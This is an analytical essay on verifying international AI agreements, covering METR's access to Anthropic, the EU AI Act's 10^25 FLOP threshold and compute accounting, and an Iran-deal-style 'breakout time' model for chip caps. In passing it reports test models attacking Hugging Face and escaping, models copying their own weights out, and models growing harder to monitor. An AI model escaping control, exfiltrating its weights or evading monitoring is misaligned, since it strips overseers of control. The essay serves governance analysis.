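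METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what access adds, although Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that it began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). In May, METR (2026) found the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's earlier risk report inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vague questions. With more access in the autumn, METR could say what had happened, and it judged that Anthropic's public report for August understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which power sensors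 could not have established.

According to thezvi, however, the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they have intellectual property to protect. He calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it hasn't been fully met in practice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, but Anthropic can narrow it as long as it rests on a voluntary promise. This is a good reason to put the access into law, as Amodei proposes.

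Governments would find it harder to trust evaluators than instruments. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and it depends on their goodwill for the next assessment. An American regulator might accept that, but a Chinese official has no particular reason to believe a Californian organisation that an American company invited in. The US government, for its part, would be very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators work at Anthropic with an employee's access. By contrast, both governments could inspect a network tap together before it was installed.

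Evaluators can also leak far more information. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

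He has a point, although the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. An agreement to slow AI research would undermine its own purpose if each side learned the other's best methods through inspections. But the redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's judgement largely on faith. METR reduced this problem a little by negotiating the right to say that Anthropic had removed something, and whether a conclusion depended on it. Its report contains a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

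Such an arrangement is good enough for a country supervising its own companies. Two rival governments could each appoint domestic evaluators and share only a few figures, such as the number of chips in research clusters and the date each new model started research work. Jointly inspected devices would have to confirm those figures, because neither government would trust the other's evaluators.

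## The EU's training-compute threshold as a compromise between aims

Outsiders can't yet reliably follow the research inside an AI company, so lawmakers have mostly settled for a simpler measure, the total computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

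The Act is a law rather than a treaty, but it applies in 27 countries and covers any company that offers a model in the EU. American and Chinese companies that do so have to report to a foreign regulator, as they would under an international agreement.

Systemic risk means a danger of widespread harm that is specific to the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control. The list doesn't include a race between states, but it covers both misuse and loss of control, so a single compute threshold has to serve against both.

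### What developers have to do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will apply the law. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written description. The developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

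If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them. Serious incidents include the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights out. Open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The developer has to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, but it doesn't need permission to begin. At the working speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a developer that used the full two weeks could pass the threshold before notifying the Commission. Most frontier runs last much longer, but the duty clearly serves to start supervision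 and not to stop a run.

### Calculating training compute

The European Commission accepts two methods. One uses the design of the model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every *token*, the unit of text that it processes, and for such a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

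6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only the parameters used per token.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For H100s, the working formula sets that share at one half. The 100-day run on 10,000 H100s would use 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and cross the EU threshold on its twelfth day.

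Deciding which computation to count toward a model's total is harder. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities before deployment, but the Commission allows several exceptions.

| Counts towards the 10²⁵ | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Training a larger model that then teaches this one |
| Later training by the same developer | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
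| Producing private artificial training data, including data the developer discards | Producing artificial data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Safety tests |

Because later training counts, a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing a run into stages and calling each stage a new model.

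Estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30%. Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only 3% below the threshold, so the model's actual compute could be on either side.

A developer can calculate a model's total training compute far more easily than anyone else can check it. Outsiders can apply the first formula to an open model if its developer says how much text it used, but companies with closed models usually publish neither of the numbers it requires. The Commission relies on what developers declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. A treaty between rivals would need such checks from the start.

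### Rebutting and extending the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and would submit evidence such as test results or forecasts of the model's abilities. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the case. If the developer succeeds, those duties end, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

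The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A developer with new evidence can ask for a reassessment after six months.

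Both procedures compare the model with the most advanced models at the time. Under the Act, the relevant abilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this isn't a fixed level. A developer could therefore have a good case for exempting an older model above 10²⁵ FLOP simply because newer ones are much better.

A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's computation and the original poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large at present.

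### Enforcement in 2026

The extra duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now request information, test models, order changes to them or their recall from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

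The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It describes one set of requests about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself.

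In October, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked the two American companies how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what they have changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these questions is about training compute. The threshold helps the regulator decide which companies to question, and the useful information comes from their answers.

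Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only its safety and security chapter and Meta didn't sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The AI Office may be too small to oversee the models that pass the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Each could bring a notification, a risk assessment to review and perhaps a dispute about the classification.

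### Thresholds in other laws and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that train such models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. Because the threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, not a presumption, a developer can't rebut it, and the state can't add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

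The table compares these thresholds with those in China's draft export rules and in two draft treaties. The last column assumes 10,000 H100s at the working speed.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²¹ | Regulation | Under 2 minutes |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 17 minutes |
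| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation | 3 hours |
| Both draft treaties | 10²⁴ | Ban | 28 hours |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Tests, risk management and incident reports, unless rebutted | 12 days |
| California | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and reports to the state | 116 days |
| China's draft, one of three criteria | 10²⁶ | Export licence | 116 days |

The bans in the draft treaties start at lower levels of training compute than most paperwork requirements. The draft treaties leave a wide safety margin, whereas legislators in the EU and California wanted to supervise the leading companies without burdening the rest of the industry. The thresholds reflect these different aims more than any disagreement about how dangerous a model of a given size is.

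A treaty could also use a threshold without banning anything. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposes a treaty that would require audits of models above the threshold, their developers' information security and how the companies are run. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. This resembles the EU's system, but the institutes could act before a model was finished. The treaty would ideally cover military models, whereas the AI Act doesn't apply to systems made exclusively for military or national-security purposes.

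### Why people with different aims support the same measure

Training compute is a single number that developers can estimate before they start training. People worried about misuse can use it to select models for testing before release. The estimate also gives people worried about loss of control notice of a model before it exists, and shows people worried about a race who is attempting a very large training run.

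An inspector can also check a developer's declared training compute against both its chips and its model, a comparison that a chip count or a test result alone doesn't allow. The number of chips at a site limits how much training could have been done there, and the model's parameter count and number of training tokens give a second estimate. If a developer declares 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its cluster and its model both suggest 10²⁶, the inspector has good reason to ask questions.

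Another reason is that the alternatives aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might allow a dangerous project only after international approval of a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use training compute as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments reliably. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now.

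Agreement on the threshold is partly superficial. People can accept the same number for different reasons as long as nobody has to change it, and the number falls short of each aim in a different way.

### Small, specialised and modified models

For misuse, the most obvious gap is in the coverage of specialised models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to predict the weather or simulate physical systems isn't general-purpose. By the same logic, a model that only designs proteins or viruses would presumably fall outside these rules however large it was. The Commission couldn't designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

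Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters in two steps:

- It first uses 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A dense model with a trillion parameters then writes 200 billion tokens of lessons for it. Writing them takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the small model on them takes another 6 × 10²².

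The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. The large model may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but none of that counts toward the small model's total. Excluding it is reasonable as accounting, since otherwise every small model descended from a frontier model would face the same duties. But the small model may have inherited the ability that made the large one dangerous.

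The rule for modified models is also poorly suited to preventing misuse. Someone who modifies a model can legally become a developer by using 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take more than six years on 16 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth as much, and people can remove a model's safeguards with much less than that.

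The Commission doesn't leave small modifications entirely unregulated. It reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks, which suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. That is a reason for developers that publish their weights to test how easily others could remove the safeguards. But this reasoning applies only if the original model is above the threshold, and V4-Pro may not be.

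Comparing a model with the best models of the day creates a further problem, because a model that helps a novice make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one appears. A year later, its developer might escape the extra duties by showing that it no longer matches the best models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) justifies a moving standard partly on the grounds that society may adapt to more advanced models. Such adaptation is plausible for hacking, where companies can fix the flaws a model finds, but less so for pathogens.

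### Loss of control and the limits of a FLOP count

The threshold works better against loss of control. A system would probably need broad abilities to escape its developer's control, and so far developers have needed very large training runs to produce such abilities for the first time. Copies and distilled versions come later, so a rule about large runs would apply when a dangerous ability first appears.

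A larger training run doesn't always produce a more capable model. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the training that follows the main run, including reinforcement learning. At the time, this later training improved models more than the main run did for the same amount of compute.

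This finding barely weakens the case for the EU rule, since both models were presumably above 10²⁵ FLOP. It is a bigger problem for any rule that ranks models by size or sets its limit near the frontier. A limit between the two models would have covered the weaker one and exempted the stronger one. The EU's method does count reinforcement learning, but it adds all FLOP into a single total as if they were equally valuable.

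Bigger main training runs don't explain the acceleration at Anthropic or GLM-5.3's gains in hacking. Large differences in training compute still matter, and nobody would expect a model trained with 10²² FLOP to rival one trained with 10²⁶. But compute is much less informative when two models are within a factor of ten of each other, and many of the hard decisions concern such models.

The EU threshold does not count inference, the computation a model uses while answering, and neither does the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that agreements might eventually have to cover inference or the later stages of training.

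Internal use may be the Act's largest gap for this aim. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, which would exclude those that attacked Hugging Face. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

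If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could punish a developer after a model escapes. It still couldn't require safeguards for a model of any size that the developer never plans to sell. California's rule on internal use is weaker in other respects but addresses this danger more directly.

### A race measured one model at a time

Training compute describes one model, but a government in a race cares about its rival's whole programme. If two states each trained a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and one ran 10,000 copies while the other ran a million, both would report the same training compute.

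The EU threshold also doesn't cover the number of runs, and neither does Miotti's draft treaty. A company could do hundreds of experiments below the threshold, and the Commission explicitly allows developers to leave out exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. Leaving it out makes sense when the aim is to describe a model, but this research may decide who wins a race.

Notifications could still calm a race a little by showing which companies are attempting large runs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A rival government would learn from this list that a model exists, which it would often know already, but would learn nothing about the computing power behind it. A limit on the stock of chips fits the aim of preventing a race much better.

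### A first filter for closer tests

Heim and Koessler gave the standard defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that regulators should first use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide which precautions a developer has to take. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the measure is crude. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and most small companies never have to deal with the regulator.

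Hooker disagreed the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold would soon cover the wrong models. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Events in the two years since then support Hooker's view of how compute relates to ability, but they don't refute the case for using compute as a filter. The EU combines its threshold with rebuttal and designation, which correct some of the errors she predicted, and its investigators have gone on to ask about incidents and safeguards. The case for the filter is weakest for models below the threshold. A filter is safe only if it selects the dangerous models for examination, and V4-Pro suggests that a model with serious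 hacking abilities can fall just below the threshold.

Designation could still cover models below the compute threshold, but somebody has to notice them first. Public tests by bodies such as AISI and CAISI would be good evidence for a warning from the scientific panel. A treaty could make this more reliable by letting a test result trigger the same duties as a large training run. The parties would then need to agree on a set of tests, and choosing a pass mark would be difficult.

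### Raising or lowering the number

The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026 but gave lower priority to new criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026.

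The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is out of date in two opposite ways. The largest training runs keep growing, so more and more models that are far from the frontier exceed it. Better methods also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. At a threefold reduction each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years.

People with different aims should therefore want to move the threshold in different directions. The EU should raise it, perhaps to California's level, if the aim is to supervise only the few companies at the frontier. Its 36 evaluators could then focus on the models most likely to develop a new dangerous ability first, which suits the aim of preventing loss of control. The EU would have to lower the threshold every year to keep a particular ability away from criminals, until it covered so many harmless models that it no longer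 worked as a filter.

A higher threshold seems better if the Commission also designates smaller models based on tests. Raising it without more testing would mainly reduce work for companies and the regulator, and would leave more of the models that matter for misuse unexamined.

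## Breakout time, from the Iran nuclear deal to AI agreements

*Breakout time is* the time a party needs, after deciding to break an agreement, to reach what the agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A regulator can use a training-compute threshold to choose which AI models to examine, but the threshold doesn't show how long other governments would have to react if a state broke an agreement.

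### How centrifuge numbers became a year

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts about 27 kilograms of it as enough for one weapon, according to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the Washington Institute think tank.

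Engineers measure the output of centrifuges in separative work units, which reflect both the quantity of uranium and how far the machines enrich it. In an example from the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Iran's centrifuges provide 6,000 units a year, and each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 17.7 units:

6,000 ÷ 17.7 ≈ 340 kilograms a year, or about one weapon's worth a month

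The example presumably starts from uranium that Iran has already partly enriched, so most of the enrichment work is already done. Figures from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* suggest how much time such a stock saves. The longer times below are consistent with starting from natural uranium, and the shorter ones presumably assume a stock of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use.

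| Centrifuges | Longer estimate | Shorter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (the deal's limit on installed machines) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (the deal's limit on operating machines) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

In the longer estimates, the number of centrifuges times the breakout time in months is always about 61,000. Breakout time is therefore a fixed amount of work divided by the number of centrifuges.

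Negotiators limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran was to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and enrich with only 5,060 of them for ten years, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Appendix D*). The United States considered a one-year breakout time long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to another Washington Institute paper.

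### What the year left out

The calculation ends when Iran has the uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out that Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and machine it into bomb parts. An actual bomb would therefore take longer than a year. Most critics, however, worried about omissions that made the one-year figure too reassuring.

One of them, the political scientist Alan Kuperman, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would use only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges when it could keep about 14,000 more as spare parts. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agreed that Iran would use the spares, but said that installing and balancing thousands of machines takes considerable time. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the answer depended on how hard the dismantling was to reverse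 (Business Insider's *There's another huge potential problem with the coming Iran deal*).

The one-year breakout time also applied only to known sites. Iran would almost certainly be caught quickly if it used a known site, so the Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought it might prefer a secret plant, a route known as "sneak-out". American intelligence agencies had long expected the same, according to the Crisis Group. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) doubted that inspectors would have enough access to rule out undeclared centrifuges. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis still considered "stealth, not speed" the most important factor (Salem, 2025, in *Analyst*).

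Finally, the time to detect a violation has to include the time to prove it, because a suspicion isn't enough to act on. Critics of a possible 24-day delay before inspections argued that Iran could clean up a small site within a couple of weeks. Inspectors might then find traces of nuclear work without being able to say what the work was, and no government would abandon the deal over that (Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*).

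### A formula for AI

The same reasoning gives a measure for AI agreements:

safety margin = breakout time − time to detect − time to respond

breakout time = preparation + training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second for each chip) + finishing work

Breakout time and detection time both start when a state decides to break the agreement. If detection time is shorter than breakout time, other governments can stop the violation before it succeeds.

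*Preparation* includes finding a building, powering and connecting the chips, and collecting data. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site is 12 months. A state that already runs such a site might need only days to reassign its chips. *Finishing work* means testing the model and connecting it to the tools it needs.

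Long preparation helps other governments only if they can see it. If a state secretly spends six months writing code and collecting data, its breakout takes six months longer, but other governments also detect it six months later. Installing thousands of chips, like reinstalling centrifuges, is easier to notice.

Suppose an agreement forbids a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold. The table uses the working speed for H100s. It also assumes 30 days each for preparation and finishing work, and 90 days each for detection and response, all of which are invented figures.

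| H100-equivalents | Training time | Breakout time | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 72 days | −108 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 176 days | −4 days |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.8 years |

With 100,000 chips, the violator finishes about when the response takes effect. If governments needed a full year to respond, as American planners assumed in Iran's case, the violator would finish about nine months before the response took effect.

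Published figures for AI are much rougher than those for Iran. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the Iran deal as a template and recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years. This is the time needed to get from the best permitted model to one that could fully automate its own development or enable biological attacks. Its author guesses that developers are one to two years from full automation at the current pace, so a pause at today's frontier would be too late to meet that target. The post therefore suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, as well as limiting chips.

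That suggestion parallels the cap on Iran's uranium stock. A violator that starts from a strong existing model has less work left, just as one with low-enriched uranium does. If existing weights could replace nine tenths of the forbidden training run, 100,000 chips would finish the rest in 12 days, compared with 116 for the whole run. The actual saving can't be calculated that simply, but a formula that assumes every violator starts from nothing will overestimate the time available. The parallel is weaker for enforcement, because inspectors can't count copies of a model's weights the way they can weigh uranium.

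### A training ban, a stock cap or removal

A ban on large training runs that leaves the chips in place gives a very short breakout time. At the working speed, a state with 4 million H100-equivalents could complete the forbidden run in about three days. It would have to expel inspectors or disconnect their equipment, so others would know at once, but they could act only during the time the state needed to prepare and complete the run. If the chips were in small groups with slow links between them, the state would first have to rewire them, which might add weeks.

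The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treated a breakout time of about four weeks or less as equivalent to a nuclear weapons capability. A state with millions of chips and a well-prepared team could have a breakout time that short while fully complying with a training ban.

A stock cap lengthens the training time only if it is very low. The number of chips that would need a year for the run is:

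10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than 0.2% of the world's current stock. A cap of several million for each side might calm a race, but it would leave a breakout time of days.

Breakout would take far longer if the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them were gone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their draft treaty keeps the chips, partly because that is politically easier, and they concede that this could make breakout time too short. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would stop a violator, but under their design enforcement might have to succeed within days.

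*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, argues for removing AI chips and the capacity to make them. It proposes that governments buy out the companies involved and pay people who hand in chips. It argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently, and that governments wouldn't need mass surveillance to find dangerous uses of chips that no longer existed. One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close entirely, since phones and laptops need its factories too. The post doesn't settle how much of the industry would survive. It concedes that removal becomes less effective over time, as more chips spread and public models improve.

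The factories matter as much as the chips, because at the rate Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026, less than five days' supply would give a state 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Hidden chips could also shorten the decade drastically. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a state that held them all to complete the forbidden run in about 39 days. They would more likely belong to many owners, and the group admits in *Additional research for Plan A* that it is substantially uncertain about secret projects. Even so, the decade is a safe estimate only if governments find nearly all the chips.

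| Agreement | Chips a violator could use | Training time, or time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban, chips stay | 4 million | 3 days |
| Cap of 1 million | 1 million | 12 days |
| Cap of 32,000 | 32,000 | 1 year |
| Removal, with some chips hidden | 100,000 | 116 days |
| Removal, with none hidden | None | A decade or more |

Another way to make a training ban safer is to shorten the time it takes to respond to a violation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). Under this plan, both countries could keep building data centres, but each could destroy the other's new chips if the deal collapsed. Each side might control the other's kill switches, or the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, where an attack would be less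 likely to start a world war (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

A kill switch that works within an hour could be more useful than a cap that adds ten days to training. But each government would have to let its rival switch off computers that hospitals and banks might rely on, and trust that no hacker could use the switch first.

### Why misuse and races need other measures

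Breakout time is much less useful for preventing misuse. If a dangerous model already exists, somebody can copy its weights within minutes, or a company can lift an access limit by changing a setting. Those times are the same whether an agreement bans training or caps chip stocks. Removing chips would help only if almost all of them were removed, since a finished model needs so few to run.

Breakout time is still useful for a dangerous ability that no model has yet, because someone must first train a model that has it. *AI Breakout Time* uses a single breakout time for automated research and biological attacks, which makes sense only until the first model with such an ability appears. After that, developers can still keep the weights secret and filter requests, but calculations about chips won't show how long those protections will last.

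Breakout has no definite end point under an agreement to prevent a race, because the agreement doesn't forbid a particular system. A government fears a change in the balance with its rivals, so the closest equivalent to breakout time is the time a rival would need to catch up or pull decisively ahead.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models breakout time for two countries that have agreed to pause, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. After a year of honest compliance, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover the programme would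 therefore find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, partly from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the resulting breakout times aren't forecasts. The calculation is more persuasive in showing that a pause becomes easier to break each month if chip stocks keep growing. Freezing those stocks would remove that effect.

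In his model, if the follower starts its secret programme at the beginning of a three-year pause, it overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first after restarting. The violation is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to gain a military advantage.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a better test for this aim, which is how much a state would raise its chance of winning the race by breaking the agreement first. By that test, removal looks less attractive than it does in the table. Another 100,000 hidden chips hardly change the balance if both sides own millions, but they could be most of the world's AI computing power if everybody else has given theirs up. Other governments would then have nothing comparable to respond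 with.

The aims also require different odds of detection. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, because a state then expects to gain no more by cheating than by complying. Those odds could be acceptable when the aim is to prevent a race, but they would be reckless if one forbidden system could escape control, since a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is over four times the most either country in the example would pay for.

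### When the forbidden level moves or is unknown

The calculation for Iran measured the time needed to reach a known quantity of uranium. For AI, the dangerous amount of training is unknown, and 10²⁷ FLOP is only an illustration. If the dangerous level is 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 chips would reach it in 12 days, but if it is 10²⁸, they would need 3.2 years.

*AI Breakout Time* allows for uncertainty by aiming for a breakout time of three years, in the hope that the true figure will be at least one. That covers a threefold error, but a tenfold error in the estimate of the dangerous level would turn a training time of 3.2 years into 116 days. Negotiators who took this uncertainty seriously would need a much larger margin.

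Better algorithms have the same effect as a lower dangerous level, but they keep reducing it. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the time in which 10,000 chips could produce the forbidden ability would fall from 3.2 years to:

- about 1.1 years after one year
- 129 days after two years
- 43 days after three years

With the same invented figures for the other terms, the safety margin would fall to nine days after two years and turn negative soon afterwards, even if nobody bought another chip. The Iran deal was meant to prevent something similar by restricting research and allowing enrichment only with the oldest centrifuges. *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter's rough calculation, suggests that Iran might now need only six to seven months even if it gave up all its centrifuges and enriched uranium, assuming it had replacements ready to install.

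*AI Breakout Time* proposes that whenever someone leaks a better method, the body running a pause should tighten the limits by ordering the strongest permitted model destroyed or by lowering the number of chips each party may hold. This would restore some of the lost breakout time if the parties obeyed quickly. The order would be hard to give because it would punish every member for one person's leak.

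Removing chips might also slow algorithmic progress. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another guessed that heavy restrictions on the chip supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. A third thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough for modest hardware, in which case even a very low cap would fail. These are opinions rather than estimates from data, but the length of a halt depends more on which of them is right than on any detail of the inspections.

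Governments can still use breakout time to compare agreements. Whatever the dangerous level turns out to be, a violator with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long to train, so a lower cap on chips makes training take longer. This holds as long as both agreements leave the violator with the same algorithms and starting model, and hidden chips don't offer a faster route.

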